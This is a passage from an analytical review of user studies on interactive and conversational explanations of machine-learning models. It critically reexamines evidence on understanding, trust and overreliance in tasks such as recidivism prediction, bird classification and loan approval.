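Interaction could strengthen whatever belief a user already holds, because people choose their own what-if queries and are likely to start with a feature they already suspect. Someone who thinks that young people reoffend more might lower a defendant's age, see the prediction move towards reoffending and feel vindicated. But in a linear model, every feature with a nonzero weight moves the score. A user who suspected the type of offence would also find some support, and neither user would know which feature mattered more without trying both.

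At the end of the two recidivism tasks, Liu and colleagues asked people which three features had most influenced their own predictions. On ICPSR, those who had used the interactive controls were more likely than those who saw static explanations to name age and the type of offence, and less likely to name prior convictions. On COMPAS, they were more likely to name race and sex, and less likely to name the seriousness of the charge. Liu and colleagues conclude that interactive explanations may reinforce human biases, but they rightly call the finding preliminary.

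The evidence is weaker than the phrase "reinforce human biases" suggests. Reinforcement means that a belief became stronger, but participants were surveyed only at the end, so nobody knows what they believed about race or age beforehand. The survey also recorded the features participants named, which may differ from the ones they used. In the pilot, most students avoided mentioning sensitive features such as race, so the answers may partly reflect how willing people were to admit using them.

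A simpler explanation for the shift is also possible. Interactive users had a menu for changing the defendant's race and a table that showed race's weight in the model, while static users saw only a coloured label. The interactive users may have learned from the display that the model used race, and then used it themselves. That would still be worrying, and Liu and colleagues say that race and gender should not be in a model that courts use. But the bias would have come from the model, and the remedy would be to remove race from it. If users were confirming their own prejudice, that might not help, because they could still see the defendant's race on the form.

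Liu and colleagues also report that interactive users were worse at identifying the important features. They judged a feature's importance by how closely it correlated with what defendants went on to do, not by its weight in the model. On ICPSR, the top three features were earlier failures to appear in court, arrests and convictions, and interactive users were less likely to name each of them. On COMPAS, the top three were prior crimes, age and race. Interactive users there named race more often, which brought their answers closer to this list, and named the seriousness of the charge, which was not on it, less often. Liu and colleagues concede in a footnote that the attention to race on COMPAS might be justified to some extent.

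On ICPSR, when people disagreed with the AI, those who had the controls while deciding were wrong more often than those who had practised with the same controls but then decided without any help. The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups had used the interactive display, so the result cannot show that people are worse at overruling the AI with an interactive display than with a static one.

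The hypothesis is still reasonable, but the only suggestive evidence for it is the drift on ICPSR away from the more informative features. A proper test would record people's beliefs before they saw any display. It would then show them defendants who were identical except for race, and measure how much race changed their decisions after static and interactive explanations. To separate prejudice from imitation of the model, some participants could use a model that ignored race.

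Prior beliefs did play a part in the pilot, but they led some students to reject what the explanation showed. One student overruled the model because a drug offence seemed minor to them. Another objected that the model linked violent offences with keeping to the terms of release. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may be more careful before trial, but students found such patterns hard to make sense of. It isn't clear that interaction had anything to do with these reactions.

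### Telling a classifier where to look

Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always…*, recruited 18 machine-learning specialists, mostly master's and doctoral students, to check an image classifier's identification of birds. Such specialists might be expected to use interactive controls better than the general public. The classifier finds the 50 training photographs most similar to a new photograph. It then divides the new photograph into a grid of 49 patches, compares them with patches in those 50, and names the species that matches best.

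The static display showed five training photographs of the named species, with marks linking the patches that matched. In the interactive version, users could also choose which patches the classifier used and see its new answer. In one example from the paper, the classifier mistakes a cardinal for a summer tanager when it uses only the body, but identifies it correctly when the user adds the beak. In both versions, users had to accept or reject the classifier's original answer.

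The researchers collected 1,400 decisions, half on photographs that the classifier had got right and half on photographs it had got wrong, so people could not gain much simply by accepting more or fewer of its answers.

| | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions correct | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

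The overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.749). Users were also about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones with either display. With the static display, they accepted right answers 45.3 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 46.2 points with the interactive display. However, the study was small. The published test statistic is consistent with a calculation that treats the 70 batches of 20 decisions as if each came from a different person. Even on that assumption, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 6.

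The more informative result is what people did after changing the patches, which they did 1.9 times per photograph on average.

| What happened when users changed the patches | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The AI was right and kept its answer | 90.80% |
| The AI was right but changed to a wrong answer | 75.21% |
| The AI was wrong and kept its answer | 52.55% |
| The AI was wrong and changed to another wrong answer | 62.11% |
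| The AI was wrong and changed to the right answer | 65.43% |

People seem to have taken an answer that stayed the same as a sign that the classifier was right. This helped when the classifier was right but hurt when it was wrong and stayed wrong. In those cases they caught barely more than half of its mistakes, compared with 60% for the static group.

Whether the classifier kept its answer was a modest clue to whether it was right. The averages above imply that it kept its answer in about 74% of the cases where it was right and roughly 28% to 47% of those where it was wrong. Someone who accepted every unchanged answer and rejected every changed one would have been right 64% to 73% of the time, which at best matches the static group. These estimates are rough, and the photographs on which the classifier changed its answer may also have been harder for people.

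Nguyen and colleagues offer two reasons for the null result. The birds were mostly large and in the middle of the picture, so the classifier usually used the right part of the image already. For some photographs, the right species was not among the 50 candidates, so no choice of patches could have led to the correct answer. Both reasons are plausible and reflect limits of this classifier and these pictures. A task with cluttered scenes might give people more to correct.

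### Liking an explanation and acting on it

Interaction might make people more satisfied with advice even if it doesn't improve their decisions. *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler, 2021) found that interaction increased satisfaction with the advice of a website that recommended hotels based on guests' reviews. All 170 participants could ask why the site had recommended a hotel, and they saw the shares of positive and negative opinions as a table, a bar chart or text. Half could also choose a feature, such as the room or the staff, read what guests had reported about it, and narrow this down to a finer detail.

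Participants given more interaction rated the explanations better and the site as more effective and trustworthy. These were all questionnaire ratings, since there is no right answer to which hotel a person should prefer. The people who could click further could also read more reviews, so the study does not separate the effect of control from that of extra information. A static page with all the reviews might have received the same ratings. The researchers also excluded people whose logs showed no effective interaction with the site, so the results describe only those who used it.

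Hernandez-Bocanegra's dissertation, *Argumentative Explanations for Recommendations Based on Reviews* (2022), reports favourable ratings both for clicking through explanations and for typing questions to a chatbot. It calls both conversational because each is an exchange of questions and answers. Under this report's narrower definition, clicking from a recommendation to the reviews behind it is an interactive explanation without dialogue.

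In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) recorded both people's answers to a trust questionnaire and their choices, which can give different pictures of trust. They had 360 people learn to tell edible from poisonous mushrooms by working through five examples with feedback. Each example came with a SHAP chart and the model's estimated probability. About half could change the mushroom's features and see the chart and probability update, while the other half saw a fixed chart.

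After these examples, participants rated their trust on a five-step scale from distrust to trust. They then saw 20 new mushrooms without any charts or predictions. For each one, they could answer for themselves or hand the decision to the model without knowing its prediction. A right answer earned 15 points, and a wrong one lost either 10 or 25, depending on the group. The share of decisions that participants handed over was the behavioral measure of trust.

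Being able to manipulate the charts had no significant effect on satisfaction with the explanations (p = 0.42), stated trust after the examples (p = 0.28) or how often people delegated (p = 0.13). It also had no overall effect on stated trust at the end. There was a weak sign that its effect on stated trust at the end depended on the size of the penalty (p = 0.047), but none of the follow-up comparisons was significant, so this may well be noise.

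Participants' stated trust differed from the trust they demonstrated. Most leaned towards trusting the model by the end, yet they had kept 65% of the decisions for themselves. They were wrong on 44.8% of the mushrooms they kept, while the model was wrong on about 20% of those they handed over. With the higher penalty, a decision of their own lost them 2.9 points on average, while a delegated one would have earned about 7. They relied on the model too little, and the interactive charts did not significantly reduce this under-reliance.

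Participants delegated without seeing the model's answer, so the experiment measures their general willingness to rely on it, not whether they would have accepted its right answers more often than its wrong ones. They had also used the charts on only five mushrooms, which is very little practice with a model that uses 12 features.

### Why understanding could rise without better decisions

Cheng and colleagues' quiz tested whether people knew how the algorithm behaves. An interactive display lets them learn this directly, for example by raising a score and seeing how the output changes. In a decision task, people have to judge when the algorithm is wrong, and changing its inputs does not reveal that. Someone who could predict every output of the ICPSR model and followed it on every familiar case would be right on 68.4% of those cases, as often as the model itself.

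In the recidivism tasks, participants saw only the seven features that the model used, so they didn't know whether a defendant had a job or a way of getting to court. They could still have noticed that the model weighed those features badly, but untrained people who are right about 60% of the time without help are poorly equipped to correct its weights. In BIOS, participants knew more about the subject, but on familiar cases the model was about 20 points more accurate than they were, so overruling it was usually a mistake.

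The ICPSR model was trained only on defendants aged 25 and over, and its predictions for those under 25 were right just 55% of the time, little better than chance. A user who knew this would have had good reason to doubt those predictions. But the slider produced a prediction for a 22-year-old just as it did for a 40-year-old, without indicating that the training data included no one under 25. Liu and colleagues suggest showing users how closely a case resembles the training data, which would be more relevant to catching errors than another way of changing the inputs.

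The incentives were different too. In the admissions experiment, studying the algorithm was the whole task, and people earned a bonus for what they learned. In the recidivism experiment, they had 20 cases to get through and the controls were optional. Interaction also had more to add in the admissions experiment, because Cheng and colleagues' closed static group had the hard task of working out the algorithm's rules from a set of examples, whereas Liu and colleagues' static display already showed which way each feature pushed the prediction.

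These experiments cannot show at what point the benefit was lost. Liu and colleagues' participants may have failed to learn how the model worked, or they may have learned it but found it no help in spotting errors. The survey question about influential features doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because it was about people's own reasons rather than the model's. A quiz like the one on admissions, given to the same people after the recidivism tasks, would have distinguished them.

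## Experiments that test understanding after a dialogue

Several experiments with dialogues include a quiz on understanding, and their results range from large gains to none. When comparing these results, it matters a great deal whether people could still use the dialogue during the test and whether people without a dialogue could read the same information.

### Looking up answers with TalkToModel

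*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) introduced a program that answers typed questions about models trained on tables of data. A language model translates each question into a command, for example to select the patients over 30, raise their body-mass index by 10 and run the predictions again. The program runs the command and puts the result into a prewritten sentence.

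The prewritten sentences repeat which patients the command selected and what it changed, so an attentive user can notice when the program has mistranslated a question. This is useful because the best translator produced exactly the intended command for only 76.8% of test questions about the diabetes data. In the user study, however, the conversational part of the program failed to resolve only six of more than 1,000 messages.

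The participants were 45 health workers, nearly all with no machine learning experience, and 13 specialists with graduate-level training in the field. They answered multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes, five with TalkToModel and five similar ones with a popular open-source dashboard, in random order. For each question they could also choose "Could not determine". In the table below, the last row is the product of the two rows above it.

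| | Health workers: dashboard | Health workers: TalkToModel | Specialists: dashboard | Specialists: TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct, of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

Participants also answered faster with TalkToModel, taking a median of 76 seconds per question compared with 159 with the dashboard. More than 80% of both groups found TalkToModel easier to use. Among the health workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard in future. Only 7 of the 13 specialists said the same, although the specialists had correctly answered every question they attempted with it. One specialist preferred to look at the data and reach a conclusion unaided.

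These differences are large, but they show how well people can find an answer with the tool open, and the same limit probably applies to the admissions quiz. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age in the prediction for patient 49, and participants could ask the program instead of answering from memory. The data support the claim that people find facts about the model faster and more reliably with TalkToModel. This is narrower than Slack and colleagues' conclusion that it helps people understand a model's predictions much better than existing tools do. Finding facts more easily is still useful to someone who needs a fact once and has no reason to memorise it.

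The dashboard's layout may also explain part of the gap. Going by the published percentages, the health workers made 57 mistakes with it, 27 of them on two questions about which features mattered most for individual patients. To answer these questions, a user had to open the tab for feature importance, switch to the explanation for a single patient, pick the right patient and rank the features. A dashboard that opened on the patient's own features might have prevented many of these mistakes without any conversation.

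### An expert posing as a chatbot

Researchers can test people after a conversation to find out what they retain. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) did this in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* with 120 university students and staff, none of whom had been involved in research on explainable AI. Each participant saw a photograph, the label an image classifier had given it, and a picture marking the regions that had influenced the classifier. For half of them, this picture was a heatmap produced by the Grad-CAM method, and for the other half it was a set of outlines produced by the LIME method.

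Sixty people then typed questions into a chat window. They believed a program was answering, but a human expert wrote the answers. This setup, called a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, shows what a very good chatbot might achieve. The other 60 kept the written page for 15 minutes, the average length of the conversations, and saw a timer in place of the chat window.

Everyone took the same test before and after. For each of five photographs, participants saw the outputs of three classifiers, which all gave the same label but came with different explanations. They had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new photographs. For example, a classifier that relied on a cat's head and body was likely to be more accurate than one that relied partly on the background. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

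| | Right choice, before | Right choice, after | Self-rated understanding (1–7), before | Self-rated understanding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, talked to expert | 38% | 53% | 4.03 | 5.30 |
| LIME, read | 37% | 40% | 4.57 | 4.60 |
| Grad-CAM, talked to expert | 82% | 92% | 4.17 | 5.43 |
| Grad-CAM, read | 81% | 79% | 4.07 | 4.40 |

With both kinds of picture, people who talked to the expert gained 12 percentage points more than people who read, or a little over half a question out of five. Their self-rated understanding also rose more, and both differences were statistically significant.

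The reading group makes it unlikely that extra time alone produced the gain. But it is an imperfect control even for time, because people learn little from spending 15 minutes with a single page they have already read. The readers seem to have found this tedious or frustrating. In the LIME group, for example, their ratings of the explanations' usefulness fell from 5.67 to 5.33.

Comparing the expert's group with the reading group does not separate the effect of conversation from the effect of extra information. The expert's group asked 397 questions, of which only 16 were about how to read the picture. Another 85 were about basic ideas in machine learning, 95 about what explanation methods are and 91 about how these methods work. People who talked to the expert therefore got introductory information that the readers did not. A third group given the same information in writing would have shown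 whether people also needed the conversation.

Such a course would be hard to write because misunderstandings are difficult to predict. Several participants thought that the heatmap measured real heat, and one asked how the software could detect it "since the animal isn't generating heat". Zhang and colleagues admit that they often failed to anticipate what people would ask. This is a good argument for dialogue, since an explainer can respond to a misunderstanding that no author foresaw. But after 60 conversations, an author who knows the common misunderstandings can address them on the page, for example by adding a line explaining that the colours don't represent temperature.

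The test also made the explanations look more dependable than they are in practice. The researchers chose photographs for which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation, so a person who learned to prefer classifiers that relied on the animal would do well. This was a fair test of whether people could read an explanation, but it does not show whether they would spot a bad classifier whose explanation looked sensible. Trust in the explanation methods also rose after the conversations, and the paper does not settle whether that trust was misplaced.

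The self-ratings did not match test scores well. Before the conversations, people with Grad-CAM chose the right classifier about twice as often as people with LIME, yet the two groups rated their understanding almost the same. Afterwards, both groups who had talked to the expert rated themselves at about 5.4, although one was right 92% of the time and the other 53%. This may be partly because the rating and the test were about different things, since a person can see that a heatmap covers the cat without knowing how the software produced it.

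In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later replaced the expert with a program called EMCEE. They built it by further training LLaVA-1.5, a language model that can also process images, on conversations it had generated itself. A separate program first removed the answers it judged false. In the researchers' test, its judgments were right about 79.5% of the time, so some errors probably remained in the training data.

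This time, 60 participants were split into three groups of 20, and each group either talked to EMCEE, talked to the original LLaVA-1.5 or read for 15 minutes. They took the same kind of test as in the earlier experiment, with two more explanation methods added. The change in scores from before to after differed significantly between the three groups (p = 0.007), and EMCEE's users did best. However, each combination of group and explanation method had only five people.

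The original LLaVA-1.5 is a useful comparison because its users also had a conversation in the same kind of window, so if EMCEE's users learned more, the reason must be the answers. Three annotators rated a sample of 30 answers from each system and found EMCEE's more accurate. They also found EMCEE's answers easier to follow, especially when the question was about the explanation on the screen. Talking to a chatbot is evidently not enough if its answers are wrong or confusing. As in the experiment with the human expert, though, no group read the good answers as a written page.

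### The same explanations as a menu or a report

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) gave both groups access to the same explanations of a model that uses details such as age and occupation to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One group read a report that listed every explanation. The other group clicked on questions from a list instead of typing their own, and the answers appeared one after another in a chat window. They could ask which attributes had mattered most, what would have to be different for the prediction to change, or what would happen if a single attribute changed. The system did not use a language model.

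The experiment had three stages. Participants first predicted incomes without help, which recorded their intuitions. In the learning stage, they predicted the model's output for a person, saw the real output and the explanations, and then predicted the output for a slightly altered version of the same person. In the final stage, they predicted the model's output for each person from the first stage, again without help. This tests understanding more strictly than the loan-approval experiment, in which participants gave reasons for their own decisions.

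People who had used the dialogue did better on the final test (p = 0.004). We can estimate from the published test statistic that a randomly chosen person from the dialogue group would score higher than one from the other group about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the dialogue made no difference. The same calculation for the opening test gives about 54%, apparently also in favour of the dialogue group, so a small head start may explain part of the gap. The published p-values match a one-tailed calculation, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The more usual two-tailed calculation gives roughly 0.008, which is still good evidence of a difference.

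The groups did not differ significantly on the altered cases in the learning stage, in how well they thought they understood the model, or in how confident they were of their final predictions. It is encouraging that scores rose but self-rated understanding did not, because the opposite should have happened if dialogue mainly created an illusion of explanatory depth.

It is less clear why the advantage appeared only at the end. The altered cases closely resembled ones that participants had just studied, so perhaps both groups could manage them while the explanations were fresh, and the dialogue group remembered more later. That would fit Mindlin and colleagues' view that people process an explanation more deeply when they have to decide what to ask. It would also fit the finding that the people who read the report often stuck to their initial predictions.

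The 15 dialogue users who improved most asked more questions than the 15 who improved least, and in particular asked more often what would happen if one attribute changed. They also tended to begin with the most important attributes and then look at them one at a time. As in Gregor's study of expert systems, this is only a correlation. Oddly, both groups rated the explanations of single changes as the least useful kind.

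A bigger worry is that the researchers recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded people who did not finish, rushed or failed the attention checks, which is normal for an online study. But they also added a meaningless attribute called "Work Life Balance" to every case and excluded anyone who used it to justify a choice in the final test. Those people may have been inattentive, or they may have paid attention and misunderstood the model. If one form of explanation led to more of this misunderstanding, the exclusions would have hidden some of it. The final groups were almost the same size (54 and 53), but they may still have lost different kinds of people. An analysis of everyone who finished would be more convincing.

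The experiment also did not equalise reading time. Even so, it is the best evidence here that the dialogue form can improve tested understanding, because participants had access to the same explanations and could not consult them during the final test. The benefit could come from having to choose a question or from getting the answers in small portions, neither of which requires software that can hold a conversation.

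### A language model against written answers

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, compared a chatbot based on a language model with fixed written help. Their 42 participants, whose jobs all involved making decisions, predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. They used a model whose charts showed how much each feature, such as temperature or time of day, added to its prediction.

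The researchers had deliberately made this model worse by training it on only part of the data, so it learned some implausible patterns, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. This allowed them to test whether people recognised the model's errors as well as whether they could describe how it worked.

Both groups had the same charts. One group could also question an assistant that ran on an OpenAI language model and could look things up in the bike-rental model. The other group had written questions and answers about how to interpret the charts. The researchers based these on questions asked in a pretest and on the topics the assistant was designed to cover.

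Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true number of rentals after each one. They then made predictions for new cases without feedback or either kind of help, for a bonus of up to £8. Finally, they answered eight questions about how the model behaved and eight about where it made its largest errors.

| | Baseline | Language-model assistant | Written Q&A | p |
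|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, share correct | 0.20 (guessing) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Error identification, share correct | 0.17 (guessing) | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Average error, in rentals | 120.56 (model alone) | 100.73 | 97.87 | 0.64 |

The assistant's users scored about a quarter of a question higher on each quiz, and their predictions were slightly worse. None of the differences was significant. Kruschel and colleagues say that a much larger sample would probably not change these results. That is too confident, because a study of 42 people cannot rule out a modest benefit.

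This experiment differs greatly from the one with TalkToModel because the assistant was removed before the test, so participants had to rely on what they had learned. If the assistant had stayed open, the chatbot group could have looked up the answers and might have scored far higher. The two results are therefore compatible, since a chat can be an excellent way to look things up without teaching people more than a written page does.

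Which of these matters more depends on the job. If people will always have the assistant, testing them without it underestimates how useful it is. But to catch errors, people need to already know enough to ask the right question.

Both groups made significantly smaller errors than the model (p < 0.001). The study had no group without help, so this result can't be attributed to either kind of help. People would know from experience not to expect more bike rentals on a windy day, and they may have learned the rest from the feedback during practice. Participants identified only about a third of the model's weak spots on the quiz, so they seem to have improved on its predictions mostly without being able to say where it was wrong.

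Several things could explain why the assistant added nothing. Kruschel and colleagues note that people made only modest use of the help available, even though they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study. The charts may also have been clear enough already. Finally, the written answers may have been a strong alternative to the assistant. Looking through a list of questions and reading the answer to one is much like clicking on questions, as people did in Mindlin and colleagues' experiment. If the benefit there came from choosing a question, both groups here could have had it.

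### Mistaking the chatbot for the model

None of these experiments recorded in much detail what people get wrong with each kind of interface, but a very small study with health workers offers some leads. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard for explaining a model that predicts heart disease. Each participant used both, and both gave access to the same model and the same three kinds of explanation. The researchers recruited ten people but kept the answers of only five, because the other questionnaires showed signs that people had used AI to fill them in or had otherwise taken part improperly for the money.

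In one task, participants had to name the feature that had contributed most to the prediction for a particular patient. With the chatbot, four of the five correctly named resting blood pressure. With the dashboard and a different patient, all five named a blood-disorder variable that was the most important feature for the model as a whole. The dashboard showed the overall ranking next to the patient's own, and two participants wrote that they could not tell which ranking they were being asked about.

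Five people are too few to show how common this mistake is, and the difference between the two patients may have made one question harder. Still, the mistake suggests a specific way a chat could help. A user who asks about patient 39 gets an answer about that patient, but a dashboard user has to work out which chart applies. The health workers who used TalkToModel also had the most trouble with this kind of question on what appears to be the same dashboard software. If this is the explanation, a clearer label on the chart might help as much as a chatbot.

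The chatbot led one participant to make a different mistake. When asked to describe the model that made the predictions, the participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model behind the chat. The predictions came from a decision tree that the researchers had trained on data from 237 people. The tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient. The language model only selected which explanation to run and did not receive the results, which the software displayed in prewritten templates.

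A doctor who makes this mistake might assume that the prediction draws on everything a large language model has learned about medicine, when it depends on a handful of measurements and was right for 80% of the patients in the researchers' test. The chatbot's fluent and sensible replies could also lead her to trust the decision tree, even though it had no part in writing them. Barbu and colleagues suggest that the dashboard may have an advantage because it keeps the model visibly separate from any conversation.

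A static explanation can cause similar confusion. In the 2023 experiment with the human expert, one participant asked whether the image classifier "uses LIME", and another asked whether the explanation method was how the model classified pictures. Both had confused the software that explains a prediction with the software that makes it. The conversation revealed the mistake, and an expert was there to correct it. Whether a chatbot reduces this confusion or adds to it probably depends on how clearly it identifies the model it is describing. Researchers could check by asking every participant at the end which program made the predictions.

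Feustel, Schindler and colleagues changed the design of their chatbot because of this problem in *Towards a Deeper Understanding*. In an earlier study, people had largely agreed with a model that the researchers had trained to be wrong. The researchers suspected that combining the predictions and explanations in one system had made the two hard to tell apart. In the new study, with 80 participants, they presented the predictor and the chatbot as separate systems. The study did not include a combined version for comparison, so the effect of the separation is unknown.

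Feustel and colleagues' results hint that people may also confuse facts about a subject with facts about a model. Their chatbot could offer general background, such as why lenders care about savings. They expected this to help people spot the faulty model, which they had trained on data with all the outcomes reversed. But in the loan scenario, agreement with the faulty model averaged 4.15 out of 5 in dialogues where people asked for background and 3.30 in those where they did not, a significant difference even after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.03). The background may have made the decisions seem more reasonable, but people chose whether to ask for it, and those who did may already have been more inclined to agree. Only 13 dialogues included such a request, compared with 27 that did not, and the study did not test whether people knew how the model worked.

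## The loan-approval experiment on dialogue and reliance

In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, 306 participants made every decision twice, once before and once after seeing the AI's recommendation. This design can show whether people reject the AI's wrong advice, which a quiz about the model cannot. The result for the GPT-4 chat is also an important part of the case that explainers built on language models increase overreliance.

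### How the experiment ran

All participants judged the same ten loan applications in random order. With each decision, they ranked the three features that mattered most to them and rated their confidence. They earned £4 for taking part and 5p for each correct final decision.

Participants got no explanation, the dashboard, the GPT-4 chat or one of two button-driven chats. The basic button-driven chat is called the "menu chat" below. The other, the "steering chat", steered users towards the reasons for their first decision and commented on the part those reasons played in each explanation. Anyone with an interface had to open at least two different explanations before moving on to the next case, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have looked at explanations by choice.

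He and colleagues picked seven applications that the AI judged correctly and three that it got wrong. It wrongly refused two applicants and wrongly approved one. In a pilot, 20 people without AI advice got about 60% right, so following every recommendation would have worked better than ignoring them all. The model was highly confident on two of its three mistakes, which suggests that those application forms gave little hint of the true answer. All the results on overreliance come from these three applications, and other mistakes might have been easier to catch.

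Aishwarya's 2023 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, reports the same experiment without the GPT-4 group. It covers the 245 participants in the other four groups. The group sizes and reliance figures are identical to those in the later paper, so the two should count as one study. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses about these four groups, meaning they recorded them before collecting data. They added the GPT-4 chat as a follow-up, without a preregistered hypothesis.

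### More agreement, similar accuracy

| | Accuracy | Agreement | RAIR | RSR | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 |
| Menu chat | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 |
| Steering chat | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059), and no group matched the AI's 70%. But all four groups with an interface agreed with the AI significantly more often than the group without one, and had a significantly lower RSR.

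Each group's average accuracy (A) and agreement with the AI (G) are also enough to calculate how many right answers the group gave when the AI was right and when it was wrong. If, out of ten decisions, a person is right x times on the AI's seven good recommendations and y times on its three bad ones, then x + y = 10A. They agree with the AI x + (3 − y) times, which equals 10G. Solving for x and y gives x = 5(A + G) − 1.5 and y = 5(A − G) + 1.5.

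| | Right answers when the AI was right (of 7) | Right answers when the AI was wrong (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.30 | 0.90 |
| Dashboard | 6.05 | 0.45 |
| Menu chat | 6.30 | 0.40 |
| Steering chat | 5.95 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 6.10 | 0.20 |

Rounding in the published averages could move each figure by up to 0.05. Compared with people who saw no explanation, users of the menu chat averaged 1.0 more right answers on the good recommendations and 0.5 fewer on the bad ones. Users of the GPT-4 chat averaged 0.8 more and 0.7 fewer, so their overall accuracy was close to that of people who saw no explanation.

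These totals depend on how often the AI was right. If it had been right on only five of the ten cases and people had behaved the same way, the group without explanations would have done best, with about 5.3 right answers, and the GPT-4 group worst, with about 4.7. But people might have trusted the AI less if it had been wrong that often.

RSR was 0.28 lower with the dashboard than with no explanation, and a further 0.18 lower with the GPT-4 chat. The larger drop, with the dashboard, is also better supported because it comes from the preregistered part of the study.

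One result favours dialogue. The menu chat was the only interface whose users had a significantly higher RAIR than people without explanations, meaning they were better at accepting correct advice. But the overall test for RAIR gave p = 0.026, which missed the strict threshold of 0.0125 that He and colleagues had set because they were testing four hypotheses. In the thesis, with four groups instead of five, the same test had narrowly passed at p = 0.012. The menu chat's RAIR was not significantly higher than the dashboard's in either analysis.

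The steering chat did no better than the menu chat on any measure of reliance. Its users learned how their own reasons compared with the model's, but they didn't have to defend those reasons or respond to the comparison.

### GPT-4 against the other chats

He and colleagues write in their abstract that conversations run by a language model amplified overreliance. This fairly describes the comparison with the dashboard, where the difference in RSR was significant, but they report no significant difference between the GPT-4 chat and either of the button-driven chats.

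A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the gap with the steering chat and 0.06 for the gap with the menu chat, and neither meets the 0.0125 threshold. With groups of this size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap in RSR of about 0.2, but the observed gaps were 0.15 and 0.12. GPT-4 may well have been worse than the other chats, but the study is too small to tell.

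The comparison is also weaker because the researchers added the GPT-4 group later, so participants were not randomly assigned between it and the other groups. The added participants don't seem to have been unusually trusting, though. The average score for general willingness to trust automation was 2.89 out of 5 in the thesis, which excluded them, and 2.88 in the paper, which included them.

They also had a much longer session, 62 minutes, for the same flat £4. This works out at less than half the £8 an hour the researchers had intended. They may have spent some of that time waiting, because each case took an average of 13 calls to the language model. People tired of a slow task have a reason to accept the recommendation and finish, and a 5p bonus gives them little incentive to argue.

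All the interfaces offered the same explainers, but the GPT-4 group also saw a different mix of explanations. People in the button-driven chats opened the plot of how one feature affects predictions in general about 14 times each, compared with 3.6 times in the GPT-4 chat. GPT-4 users used SHAP charts, counterfactuals and what-if queries more. The buttons always appeared in the same order, which may have pushed people towards the general plots.

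GPT-4 may also have acted as a second adviser. Its 61 users sent 1,946 messages, or about three per case, and around 40% were based on questions the interface suggested. In other messages, users asked GPT-4 for its own opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. He and colleagues don't report how it answered. If it usually agreed with the recommendation, that agreement alone could have persuaded users, however well or badly GPT-4 explained the model.

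### A ratio with at most three cases

Each person's RSR was based on at most three cases, and the scores were mostly 0 or 1. The GPT-4 group had a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.29, close to the maximum of 0.31 that would occur with that mean if every score were 0 or 1.

Someone whose first answers repeated all three of the AI's mistakes had no eligible case. Neither the paper nor the thesis states how the researchers scored such people, but the published statistics suggest that they were given a score and included in the average. He and colleagues compared the groups with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks everyone's scores and produces a statistic, H. When scores are nearly all 0 or 1, H is close to the share of the variation between groups multiplied by one less than the number of people. With all 306 people included, the published means and standard deviations give an H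 of about 38.2, and the paper reports 38.26. With a third of the people excluded, the same means and standard deviations would give about 25.

That number was probably zero. In the steering chat, people were right in 55% of the cases where they had first disagreed with the AI. For a person with both kinds of disagreement, this percentage is a weighted average of RAIR and RSR, so it cannot be higher than both. Yet the group's RAIR (0.52) and RSR (0.26) were both below 55%. Counting people with no eligible case as zeros would lower both ratios. Leaving those people out could also put both ratios below 55%, because the averages would then cover different sets of people, but it would not explain the value of H.

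Scoring people without an eligible case as zero would change what RSR means. Suppose that 40 people in a group of 60 have an eligible case and keep their right answer 30% of the time. If the other 20 count as zero, the group's RSR is 0.20 instead of 0.30, although those 20 never gave up a right answer. Zeros would also help explain why discrimination is negative in every group, from −0.08 without explanations to −0.41 with GPT-4. Taken literally, these values mean that people yielded more readily to wrong advice than to right advice. Some of them may have, since two of the three mistakes were made with high confidence, but zeros would lower both ratios and exaggerate the effect.

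The problem may also affect the groups unequally. Aishwarya found that users of the two button-driven chats agreed with the AI more often than people without explanations, even before they saw its recommendation. They had apparently learned from earlier cases to judge applicants as it did. If they also copied its mistakes, they would have fewer correct initial answers to keep, and their RSR would fall even if no one abandoned a correct answer after seeing the recommendation. A bank should still worry about loan officers who make the model's mistakes on their own, but a warning beside each recommendation would come too late to prevent those mistakes.

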